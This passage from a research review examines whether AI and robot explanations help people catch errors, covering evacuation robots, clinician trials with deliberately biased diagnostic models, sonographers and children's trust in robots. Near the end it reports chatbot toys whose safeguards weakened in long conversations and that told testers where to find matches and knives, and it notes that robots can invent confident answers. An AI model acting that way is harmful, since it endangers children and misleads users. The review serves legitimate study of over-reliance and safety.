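| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| A mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, a crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| A mistake and a crowd | Under 12% | 3% |

People in the simulation therefore took account of the robot's record, and even more of what other people were doing.

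Later physical experiments have again found that nearly everyone follows the robot. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, set off a smoke alarm without warning during a study with 112 people, some alone and some in groups. A robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and about 95% followed it, though following is a mistake only when the robot is wrong.

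*Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes plans for harder tests, in which the robot would change its directions partway through or actors would ignore it. The test with actors is especially useful because the people in Robinette's building had no crowd to show them another way out.

### Explanations that persuade people to follow

If people follow a faulty robot too readily, an explanation could make the problem worse. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) report a simulated evacuation in which 319 people interacted with a robot that had made a mistake. Apologies, promises and extra reasons to trust the robot could restore people's trust, but only when the robot offered them while asking people to trust it again, not immediately after the mistake.

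Wagner's slides list some of the messages, including "I had trouble seeing the room, but I fixed my camera." Someone escaping from a fire has no way to check whether the camera caused the error or whether it has been fixed.

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, varied the robot's explanation. About 60 people in each group followed a virtual robot on a roundabout route to a meeting room. An emergency then began, and a crowd ran one way while the robot pointed the other. The robot asked, "Excuse me, would you like to follow me", with or without giving a reason.

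| Reason in the robot's message | Share who followed |
|---|---|
| No message at all | 12% |
| An invitation with no reason | 22% |
| "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The most persuasive reason was misleading, because the two exits were equally far away. Participants could not see this, and the message contained nothing they could check. The reason worked the same way as the reassuring explanation for the laundry robot.

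The smaller differences are uncertain. "Because I am a robot" has the form of a reason but explains nothing, and people who saw it did not follow the robot significantly more often than people who got the bare invitation or no message. The researchers tested each pair of messages at the usual 5% level. With a strict correction for ten comparisons, only the difference between no message and the message about the closest exit would remain significant, and the group with no message came from an earlier study.

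A longer explanation did not persuade more people to follow the robot. In a further experiment with 120 people, a robot that described the emergency and how it finds exits persuaded 39% to follow, compared with 42% for the short message about the closest exit. The longer explanation also added about 7.5 seconds to the time people took to get out. The paper gives a p-value of 0.004 for this delay, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.05, so the delay is less certain than the paper suggests.

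People may also accept a robot's reasons when they are not in a hurry. Wagner's slides summarise a 2017 study by Booth and colleagues, who tested whether students would open a secure door for a robot. The students had recently received a security warning and did not know they were in an experiment. When the robot had an excuse for entering, 80% opened the door. In interviews afterwards, 15 people said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, but 13 of them had let it in anyway. A better understanding of the risk might not have changed what those 13 did.

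### Operators who supervise automation

The results are more encouraging for trained operators who watch automation on a screen, such as navigators on a ship. Researchers in this field usually call the property "agent transparency", and a common scheme divides it into three levels. At the first level, the display shows the system's goals and intentions. The second level adds the reasons for the system's advice, and the third adds the predicted outcome of following it.

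A systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) covered 17 controlled experiments. It forms part of van de Merwe's 2024 thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. When operators supervised a more transparent system or responded to its proposals, they tended to perform better and know more about what was going on (situation awareness), without extra mental workload. The results varied with the task and with how well the display combined the extra information with what operators needed for their main job.

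This conclusion from the review does not cover people who only monitor a system. The resident in the corridor is closer to this group because she watches the laundry robot but does not direct it or approve its plans. She also lacks a navigator's training and screen.

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 34 navigators were asked to interpret information from a system that steers ships away from collisions and groundings. The thesis reports that transparency affected their awareness and performance but not their workload. The task is realistic, and a navigator who misreads such a system could run a ship aground. But interpreting the display correctly does not show that a navigator would take control of the ship in time.

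These studies provide less evidence about over-reliance. Bhaskara's review for the Australian defence department, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, presents transparency as a possible way to improve appropriate reliance. It examines outcomes such as performance, response time, awareness, usability and workload, none of which shows by itself how often operators followed wrong advice. Other reviews have linked greater transparency to more accurate use of automation, without slower decisions. But overall accuracy can be high even when operators fail to catch errors, as in the calculation for the laundry robot.

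### Why so few experiments measure physical risk

None of these experiments counted collisions or injuries. The tea experiment recorded time, and the evacuation experiments recorded which exit people chose. Most of the evidence on cobots concerns how quickly people identify a goal or how safe they feel.

Experiments on whether people act more safely around a transparent robot are hard to run, partly for ethical reasons. Wagner points out that people who believe a staged fire is real might panic and put themselves at risk, while people who don't believe it may not behave as they would in a real fire. An ethics board also has to approve the deception. At a university, word spreads so fast that researchers may have only a few days before everyone knows the fire is staged. Cobots raise a similar ethical problem. To test whether a signal prevents collisions, researchers would have to let a robot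 come close to hitting people who get no signal.

The other reason is that collisions are rare. Suppose a cobot hits a worker once in every 10,000 encounters and a signal halves this rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to observe about 470,000 encounters with the signal and as many without it, whereas Dragan and colleagues had 54 test trials.

Researchers can measure what happens before an injury, such as how close people come to a moving arm or how fast they step back. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* records people's speed, their distance from the robot and how long they take to respond to the alarm. These measurements are better than questionnaires, since Wagner found that people's movements often conflicted with what they said they had done. Researchers could also use a padded or virtual robot, which could make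 mistakes without hurting anyone.

Wagner suggests using large simulations to find the most promising factors and then testing those in a few realistic experiments. These experiments are necessary because his own group has had mixed results when it tried to confirm simulated findings with physical robots.

Distance needs careful interpretation even when it is measured well. Some of the people who prepared tea orders kept further from the arm when it moved erratically, so the least transparent robot would have looked the safest if distance were the only measure.

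## Randomised studies of AI explanations with clinicians

Diagnostic software is easier to test safely than a moving robot. Researchers can use past patients whose diagnoses they already know, show doctors as much wrong advice as the study needs, and count how often the doctors follow it. The strongest controlled evidence on whether explanations help people notice a system's errors therefore comes from studies with clinicians.

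### What clinicians see

Most explanations of medical images are heat maps, which colour the parts of a scan that most affected the software's output. One common method calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly:

h_i = |∂f(x) / ∂x_i|

Here *x* is the scan, *f(x)* is the software's score for a disease such as pneumonia, and *h_i* is the heat at pixel *i*. Another method covers one part of the scan at a time and records how much the score changes. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. In 37 of them, the explanations were heat maps or other importance scores.

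Software can also justify its output by showing similar cases. A program that estimates the age of a fetus might show part of a 30-week ultrasound image that resembles the new image. A counterfactual explanation shows a small change to the image that would have changed the diagnosis.

When a model uses questionnaires and test results, its explanation is often a list of features. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic about a model that predicts which of four treatments a new patient needs. The model lists the features that count for and against each prediction, and plots how uncertain the prediction is. The psychologists felt this resembled their own reasoning, but would rely on the model only for low-risk tasks, such as screening patients before an interview.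 The interviews were about trust, so they can't show whether the psychologists would make better decisions.

Written explanations range from a phrase to several paragraphs. A skin cancer program might name a warning sign that dermatologists already use and outline it on the image. A chatbot can write a full argument for a diagnosis.

### A trial with deliberately biased software

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran the trial that most directly tests whether explanations protect patients from faulty software (*JAMA*, 2023). They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read vignettes (short case descriptions) of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or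 chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) had caused the respiratory failure.

Two vignettes came without AI advice, to measure the clinicians' own accuracy, and six came with a model's rating for each disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map with each rating and 231 to see the rating alone. Each clinician saw ratings from a standard model in three of the six vignettes and ratings from one the researchers had deliberately biased in the other three.

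The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Software can pick up such shortcuts by accident. For example, Jenna Wiens, one of the senior researchers, says a model trained on records in which doctors underdiagnosed heart failure in women could learn that being a woman lowers the risk.

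| | Accuracy without a heat map | Accuracy with a heat map |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% (+2.9 points) | 77.4% (+4.4 points) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3 points) | 63.9% (−9.1 points) |

The biased models hurt clinicians' performance more than the standard model helped it, as AHRQ PSNet's US government summary, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), also notes. The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

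Heat maps may still have an effect, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse with them to 7.2 points better. But even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were with no AI. That is a poor result for regulators such as the FDA, whose transparency principles assume that good information helps users notice errors.

A hospital could easily overlook the problem. If the model were biased for one patient in ten and worked normally for the rest, average accuracy would rise by about 3 points while accuracy for that tenth of patients would fall by 9, based on the trial's figures for advice with heat maps.

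### Why the heat maps failed

The heat maps did reveal the fault. In one example, the model rated pneumonia as likely and the map highlighted bones outside the lungs, because bone density is a clue to age. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it. The explanation faithfully showed what the model had used, so a more faithful one would not have solved the problem.

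Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, point out that heat maps in general show which parts of an image influenced a model, but not what the model detected there. A clinician who noticed the highlighted bones still had to work out that bone density indicates age, and that the model was responding to the patient's age and not the infection. She then had to set the rating aside and make the diagnosis herself, which clinicians in this trial did correctly 73% of the time. Jabbour similarly says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

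A sentence such as "This rating depends mainly on the patient's age" would have spared her some of that work. But it might not have been enough, because a doctor could think age is a reasonable clue to pneumonia.

Clinicians may also pay too little attention to heat maps. Ud Din and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which physicians looked at them no more when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. In another study they describe, ten radiologists rated heat maps of prostate scans poorly because the maps often marked the wrong place. Nicolson and colleagues cite evidence that some methods produce maps that do not depend on the underlying model. A doctor who has seen many misplaced highlights could reasonably dismiss a highlighted collarbone as another mistake in the map.

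A persuasive explanation may also make wrong advice more convincing, a danger that *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls the "white box paradox". Jabbour's trial found no sign of this on average, as clinicians using the biased models did slightly better with heat maps than without them. Other experiments have found signs of the effect.

### When average accuracy rises but people catch fewer errors

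*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI's advice was correct in 75% of trials. Some participants saw only an overall recommendation, while others also saw a separate recommendation for each type of data and a written explanation. The table gives the results per 1,000 decisions.

| | Right advice followed (of 750) | Wrong advice overridden (of 250) | Appropriate decisions (of 1,000) |
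|---|---|---|---|
| Overall recommendation only | 509 | 110 | 618 |
| With separate recommendations and explanations | 581 | 89 | 669 |

The richer display increased the total number of appropriate decisions by about 51, even though participants let through 21 more errors. They had become more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, and no better at telling the difference. The reassuring explanation has the same effect in the expected-harm calculation for the laundry robot. Here the richer display does more harm than good if missing an error is over 3.4 times as bad as rejecting good advice. Missing a cancer is probably far more than 3.4 times as harmful as ordering an unnecessary second look.

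Average accuracy can't show whether an explanation makes patients safer, yet most studies with clinicians don't report accuracy separately for cases where the AI was wrong.

### Dermatologists and melanoma

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the more favourable results. In the study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 magnified images of skin lesions, half of them melanomas and half harmless moles. They first worked with an AI that gave only its diagnosis, then saw the same images with an AI that also named the visual feature behind its diagnosis and marked it on the image.

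The dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). This gain of 2.8 points is less than half an image per dermatologist. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Experience did not predict who would benefit. In the subgroup of 25 who used a dedicated eye-tracking device, the gain was similar but not statistically significant.

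The main weakness is that everyone saw the explanations in the second of the two phases, so some of the improvement could have come from looking at the images again. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors remember medical images poorly, citing research on radiology. That makes memory a less likely cause, but it does not rule out practice with the task. A control group that used the AI without explanations in both phases would have shown whether repetition caused any of the improvement.

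Even if the explanations caused the gain, they may not have helped anyone catch errors. The AI had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on the set from which the researchers drew the images, so a dermatologist could improve just by agreeing with it more often. In the 753 cases for which the researchers analysed eye movements, dermatologists disagreed with the AI 109 times without explanations and 95 times with them. This increase in agreement is small, but it may be enough to explain the gain in accuracy, which is also small. Explanations that mainly lead people to follow a good system are useful only for the lesions that the system classifies correctly.

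### Sonographers and appropriate reliance

Nicolson and colleagues measured reliance more directly. They asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images. The clinicians worked first without AI, then with a model's estimates, and finally with both its estimates and explanations that compared each image with parts of earlier images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimates, and to 14.3 when the explanations were added, though this last improvement was not statistically significant.

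The researchers calculated how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

For example, a sonographer who first says 200 days, sees the model's estimate of 220 and changes her answer to 213 has a weight of advice of 0.65. The average was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, again not a significant difference.

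A high weight of advice is desirable only when the advice is good. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance by whether the advice is correct, which is hard to apply to fetal age because nearly every estimate is off by some number of days. Nicolson and colleagues instead compare the model's error with the clinician's. Reliance is appropriate when the clinician relies on a model whose estimate is closer than hers, or does not rely on one whose estimate is further off. Relying on a worse model is over-reliance, and not relying on a better one is under-reliance.

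Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2% with explanations, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.3). The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. The researchers also used a statistical test meant for separate groups, which makes a change within the same group harder to detect.

The measure also needs careful interpretation when the model is much more accurate than its users. This model's average error on its own was 9.4 days, so clinicians would have been more accurate if they had always copied it. If a model is closer than the clinician in 80% of cases, someone who copies it blindly scores 80% for appropriate reliance, which is higher than these clinicians scored.

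Clinicians responded very differently to the explanations. With them, one clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Those who said they found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including experience and attitudes to AI, predicted who these clinicians would be. A hospital therefore could not easily have decided in advance which clinicians should receive explanations.

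### What the reviews count

Reviews from 2026 give very different impressions of how often explanations work. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) included only studies with at least 30 clinicians.

| Review and outcome | Studies | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
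| Ud Din and colleagues, diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Jackson and colleagues, performance | 13 | 5 | – | 6 | 2 |
| Ud Din and colleagues, safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The count of 23 favourable studies overstates the support for explanations, because it includes an experiment in which heat maps made no significant difference to accuracy. The 35 neurosurgeons in the experiment read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy without AI, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with AI and heat maps, so nearly all of the gain came from the AI's prediction. When surgeons changed a decision after seeing a heat map, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

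Of the 51 studies, 33 also had ten clinicians or fewer. None had more than 118 participants, so the review's counts don't include Jabbour's trial, which was larger.

The safety row matters most here, and it rests on only six studies. In one, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, although the researchers had deliberately included cases it misclassified. In another, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed. Ud Din and colleagues also describe a larger experiment, which they did not count because its researchers had designed the explanations by hand. In 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, heat maps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, even with numerical details added.

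Jackson and colleagues found three studies in which explanations lowered performance specifically when the AI was wrong. They also found two in which explanations of incorrect advice reduced clinicians' trust in the AI, which is the desired effect for safety.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of research. Of 53 studies that featured explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported benefits, such as better accuracy or easier interpretation. But 22 studies, including some of those 38, reported that the format mattered, with some explanations adding to clinicians' mental workload or leading them to over-rely on the AI.

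Little of this research took place during real care. In one study that did, 45 emergency physicians saw heat maps while interpreting chest X-rays for Covid-19 and did not change their diagnoses. Another such study, at three centres, reported a significant improvement. Ud Din and colleagues found almost no evidence on whether patients did better.

### Meta-analyses

The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) pooled effect sizes from experiments on explained AI. People performed better with explained AI than with no support, but explanations added little to the benefit of AI advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller.

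*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed a broader set of over 100 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Adding AI helped when the person was better than the AI at the task, but when the AI was better, involving a person made the results worse.

People probably need to be good at a task themselves to know when to overrule a machine, but hospitals have the most reason to buy software that outperforms their staff. For example, even with explanations, the sonographers' errors were about 50% larger than the model's. This complicates rules that rely on human oversight.

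### Would better explanations work?

Defenders of explanations can reply that most of these studies tested heat maps, which may be among the least useful kinds. Ud Din and colleagues think that similar cases, counterfactuals and familiar clinical concepts are more promising. In prostate imaging, heat maps did not help ten radiologists find lesions, whereas seven radiologists scored scans more accurately with interactive explanations based on clinical concepts. In the largest experiment in their review, 118 people trusted counterfactuals more than heat maps and were more satisfied with them. But the participants were not experts, and trust and satisfaction do not show that people would catch errors.

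*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* offers some support for explaining AI recommendations to clinicians. Recommendations alone did little for clinicians' accuracy in choosing insulin doses, but recommendations with reasonable explanations improved it significantly. The researchers suggest that doctors may be unwilling to follow a "black-box" tool. If so, the explanations corrected under-reliance on good advice, which can benefit patients but is different from helping clinicians catch bad advice.

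Heat maps can also work well in the right task. In the 2024 preprint *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues gave them to experts carrying out inspections. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate was five times lower with heat maps than with unexplained AI. A likely reason is that an inspector can look at the marked spot and see whether there is a defect, while a doctor who looks at a marked patch of lung still has to decide what disease it shows.

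Explanations sometimes expose errors. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology reports* describes cases in which the AI and the reader were both wrong at first, but the reader reached the right answer after seeing the AI's explanation. The readers were members of the public, and a clinician with a firm opinion might respond differently.

Other evidence suggests that changing the format of explanations will not be enough. The 2026 meta-analysis found no significant difference in performance between types of explanation. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of six clinicians in which explanations based on concepts and typical examples raised confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones.

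*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of presenting a chatbot's reasons to 22 general practitioners as it helped them diagnose lung conditions. Each doctor saw 40 cases, with the chatbot's reasons set out as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The researchers also varied how often the chatbot's suggestions were wrong.

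The format had no significant effect on doctors' accuracy, but it did affect their trust. On a five-point scale, they rated their trust in the chatbot at 4.17 with highlighted text and 3.02 with a table. The chatbot's reliability affected both accuracy and trust. Doctors were right 97.5% of the time with the more reliable version and 95.5% with the less reliable one, which they also trusted much less.

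Accuracy was so high throughout that no format could have improved it much, and everyone worked with an explanation, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether explanations help doctors. It does show that a designer can raise trust by changing the layout, without making the doctor or the software more accurate.

Better explanations might still work, especially if they give clinicians something to check for themselves. But nobody has yet shown this in a trial that was as large as Jabbour's and also included wrong advice.

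### Making clinicians think first

Some researchers try to change how people use AI advice instead of explaining it better. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes methods that push users to weigh the evidence for themselves. One is cognitive forcing, which interrupts the habit of accepting an answer, for instance by making a doctor record her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's.

A clinician who decides before seeing the AI's advice has something to compare it with. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that deciding first can prepare people mentally for an explanation, but can also anchor them to their first answer, so that they engage less with the AI. Jackson and colleagues cite hospital deployments in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their initial judgement, and patients' outcomes did not change. Deciding first may therefore reduce over-reliance but increase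 under-reliance, and a hospital would need to know the size of both effects.

The two studies with favourable safety results in Ud Din and colleagues' review both made clinicians compare alternatives. One used a "judicial" format, which gave ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis. Their accuracy improved, and their trust matched the AI's performance more closely. The other used "frictional" AI, which showed 16 clinicians similar past cases instead of marking up the image. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% without signs of complacency. These are the most promising safety results so far, but the studies included only 26 clinicians in total and need repeating on a larger scale. Comparing alternatives also takes effort, and busy staff may start to skip it.

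Showing clinicians how certain the AI is has a similar appeal because it directs their attention to doubtful cases. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which this improved diagnoses overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI's displayed certainty was high. Displaying certainty does not protect against a model that gives a wrong answer with high certainty, as Jabbour's biased models could for a patient over 80.

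The EU AI Act's remedy for automation bias is to make overseers aware of it. The evidence on whether this works is indirect and mixed. Strong and colleagues report that targeted training on AI tools and their explanations was associated with better diagnoses and more appropriate reliance, particularly among novices. In the studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed, knowing more about AI either made no difference to clinicians' performance or made it worse. But a warning about automation bias is more specific than general knowledge of AI, and a trial like Jabbour's could test such a warning directly by giving it to half of the clinicians before they see the biased advice.

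## Studies of children, older people and other lay users in homes and schools

Young children and people with dementia may need explanations of AI and robot behaviour most, but they are also the least likely to notice a misleading one. A doctor can compare a wrong diagnosis from software with her own, but a seven-year-old usually can't check what a talking toy tells her, and a resident with dementia may not be able to judge whether his robot seal is really pleased to see him.

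### What people say they want to know

Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 people online for *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, a study of what people would ask a household robot. Only a third had ever interacted with a robot, and four had programmed one. Each person watched four or five short videos of robots doing chores, such as folding clothes or cooking shrimp, and read two reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. Together, the participants then wrote 1,893 questions they would want the robot to be able to answer, and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5.

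| Subject of the question | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Details of what the robot did | "What temperature did you cook the food at?" | 21.4% |
| What it is able to do | "Can you wash the dishes for me too?" | 12.6% |
| How well the task went | "Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat?" | 10.7% |
| Why it did something | "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?" | 9.8% |
| Possible problems | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" | 6.1% |
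| What it will do next | "Will you dry the dishes after washing them?" | 1.5% |
| The limits of its abilities (also counted in the second row) | Whether an object would be too heavy | 0.9% |

"Why" questions, the focus of most research on explainable robots, made up less than a tenth of the questions people asked and had the second-lowest average importance rating, at 3.58. Questions about possible problems had the highest, at 4.01. The gap is under half a point, and no category averaged below 3.5, so people thought nearly everything they asked deserved an answer.

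People rarely asked what the robot would do next or what it could not do, although both matter a great deal to the resident facing the laundry robot. This is probably because the videos showed robots completing their tasks, usually with nobody nearby or with someone who just watched or took an object from the robot. A person standing in the robot's way would have more reason to ask where it was going. The format did affect what people asked about. Details of what the robot had done accounted for 36% of the questions about the written reports, compared with 16% of those about the videos.

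People with little experience of robots asked more about simple facts, while those with more experience asked more about possible problems and how the robot made decisions. The experienced group had only 24 people, so the difference is uncertain. If it is real, the people most likely to misjudge a robot are also less likely to ask about possible problems.

*Who Owns the Robot?* (Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues, 2025) reports on three workshops about robots that coach people in mental wellbeing. Six visitors to a science festival tried one of two robots, while 12 people at a conference for women in computing and four academics watched a video of one. One participant wanted the robot to explain what it could offer, "what the limits are" and the "potential risks". Another thought it should be able to answer questions about its intentions and abilities. Participants also worried that users might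 trust the robot too much and tell it too much about themselves, and that children might become attached to it.

All 22 participants filled in a worksheet that listed six ethical issues, including transparency and physical safety, so it is unsurprising that they raised both. At least nine of them had a background in computer science and may have known better than most people what to ask. The study recorded their concerns but did not measure whether anyone became attached to a robot or was harmed.

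### Why these wishes do not show what keeps people safe

People cannot ask about something they do not know exists. In *What you need to know about a learning robot* (Beierling, Richter and colleagues, 2023), ten people with no technical background trained a robot arm to play miniature golf. The robot showed two strokes at a time, and the user could "like" either, both or neither. Users knew that their ratings mattered but did not understand how the robot used them. They thought the robot learned in a similar way to a person, and they paid most attention to things they could see, such as the ball and the speed of the stroke.

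Experts are not necessarily better at knowing what to explain. Beierling and colleagues also asked nine specialists to explain the learning method to lay users, and nearly all the explanations contained ideas that lay users did not understand. They therefore recommend finding out what users have misunderstood or do not know, and explaining only that. This seems a better starting point than a list of users' questions, but they have not yet tested whether such explanations help anyone train a robot or use one safely.

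People may also choose robots for reasons that have little to do with what they say they want. At the science festival, most visitors explained their choice of robot by its appearance. One chose the smaller robot because it had "a really cute face", and another chose the larger, more human-looking one because they could chat with it "like a therapist". Choosing a robot for a short demonstration carries little risk, so people might choose one for their home more carefully.

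A robot that answers every question may not make anyone safer. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without access to records of what the robot did may make up its answers. A person who asks "Did you turn off the cooker?" and gets a confident, invented "yes" is worse off than someone who gets no answer and goes to look. Axelsson and colleagues suggest giving the robot a list of frequently asked questions that it can answer. These answers would be easier to check in advance, but the list, like the higher user levels in IEEE 7001, helps only people who think to ask.

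### Telling children that a robot has no feelings

In *Shall I Trust You?*, Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020) had preschool and school-age children play with either a human or a humanoid robot, and found no substantial difference in how much the children trusted their partner.

van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities*, tested whether an adult's explanations would change how children saw a robot. At six Dutch primary schools, 144 children aged 8 and 9 spent about 12 minutes with the humanoid robot Nao, which chatted, told a story, danced and played a guessing game. An experimenter interrupted 14 times. For half the children, chosen at random, she explained what the robot lacked, for example that it could not be happy or sad. She also turned it to face the wrong way so that they could see it carry on regardless. The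 other children heard unrelated facts of about the same length, such as what creatures appear in fairy tales. The robot said the same things to everyone.

| Average score, from 1 to 5 | Unrelated facts | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| It can think, feel and choose | 3.53 | 1.60 |
| It is like me | 2.74 | 1.89 |
| I trust it | 4.33 | 3.89 |
| I feel close to it | 3.89 | 3.75 |

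All the differences except the one for closeness were statistically significant. Earlier studies had found that showing children how a robot works, or introducing it as a machine, barely changed their view of it. Van Straten and colleagues suggest that their explanations worked because they dealt with the robot's mind. Children can accept that people built a robot and still believe it has feelings.

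The result for closeness is less certain, because the sample was too small to rule out a fall of nearly 0.4 points. *Transparent robots* (2023), a later experiment with 276 children aged 8 to 10, had the robot itself tell children that it was a machine without human psychological capacities. Both trust and closeness fell. The robot's own disclosure may have had more effect than an adult's, or the larger sample may have made a small effect easier to detect.

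It is unclear whether less trust made the children safer. They still trusted Nao quite strongly after the explanations, and the questionnaire asked whether the robot was honest and could keep a secret. The answers matter for a toy that records conversations, but they don't show whether a child would follow the robot's advice. The researchers asked the questions straight after the session, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. The experimenter also corrected the children's impressions of the robot more than once a minute, which parents and teachers are unlikely to do.

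The explanations were also incomplete. A research assistant was controlling the robot from elsewhere in the room, and most children did not notice. The experimenter told them that a computer inside Nao determined what it did, but did not mention the assistant. The researchers had practical reasons for this, and suggest studying the effect of telling children about remote control. The omission is still significant, because a child who tells a robot a secret should know if a person may be listening.

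Descriptions of a robot's mind can also increase trust. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) told 287 children aged 6 to 9 that identical-looking robots had different mental capacities. On factual matters, the children placed more trust in robots described as able to think and perceive than in robots described as having emotions. Differences in how they judged the robots appeared between ages 7 and 8 and grew with age. Younger children may therefore not adjust their trust when an adult explains what a robot can do, while older children may trust a robot too much if its manufacturer exaggerates its abilities.

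### Children who copy a robot's wrong answers

In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) measured what children did when robots were wrong. They used psychologist Solomon Asch's 1950s test, in which a participant says which of three lines is the same length as another. The answer is easy to see, but the rest of the group sometimes gives the same wrong answer before the participant responds.

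At a school in Plymouth, 22 children aged 7 to 9 took the test with three Nao robots, and 21 took it alone. The robots gave the wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds, and in those rounds the children with robots did significantly worse than the children on their own. The University of Plymouth reported average scores of 87% alone and 75% with the robots. Scores did not drop in the six rounds that the robots got right, so the children were probably not just distracted by the novelty of the robots.

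In the 12 critical rounds, 74% of the wrong answers (not of all answers) given by children with the robots matched the robots' answer. There were two wrong lines to choose from, so a child could also match the robots without copying them. If the children's own mistakes were evenly split between the two lines, copying caused about half of the errors.

Adults taking the line test conformed to three people who gave wrong answers, but not to the robots. In the evacuation experiments, nearly all the adults followed a robot. Adults taking the line test could see the right answer for themselves, whereas people leaving a smoky building could not easily tell which exit was better, so adults may resist a robot mainly when they can check what it says. Children sometimes followed the robots even when they could check.

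Vollmer and colleagues did not test how far children of this age would conform to other children, so robots may influence them more or less than classmates do. The experimenter also treated the robots as fellow participants, so the children may have been deferring to her. A teacher who introduces a classroom robot could give it the same authority.

Nobody warned the children that the robots might be wrong. Researchers could test whether a warning helps by giving one to half the children before the line test. Van Straten's explanations might not be enough, because a child can believe that a robot has no feelings and still assume that it is good at measuring lines.

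### AI toys and tutors

The Nao in the Dutch study could say only what was in its program, and the experimenter told children that it couldn't respond to whatever they said. Toys with a language model can, so children need a different explanation, including a warning that the toy can make things up and may give them unsuitable answers.

In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested toys with built-in chatbots. Some toys told testers where to find matches or knives, discussed sexual topics in detail, or acted dismayed when a tester said it was time to leave. One of the worst was Kumma, a teddy bear much like the fictional RoboTED. Kumma's safeguards weakened as conversations got longer. Its maker withdrew it after the report and later put it back on sale.

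Adults tested the toys, so the report shows what the toys might say to a child but not how a child would react. Still, disclosure would be a weak defence against these faults. A four-year-old who knows that her bear is a machine can still go and look for the matches, and a warning in the manual would not help unless her parents also listened to the conversations. A toy that will not discuss matches with her would be more reliable protection.

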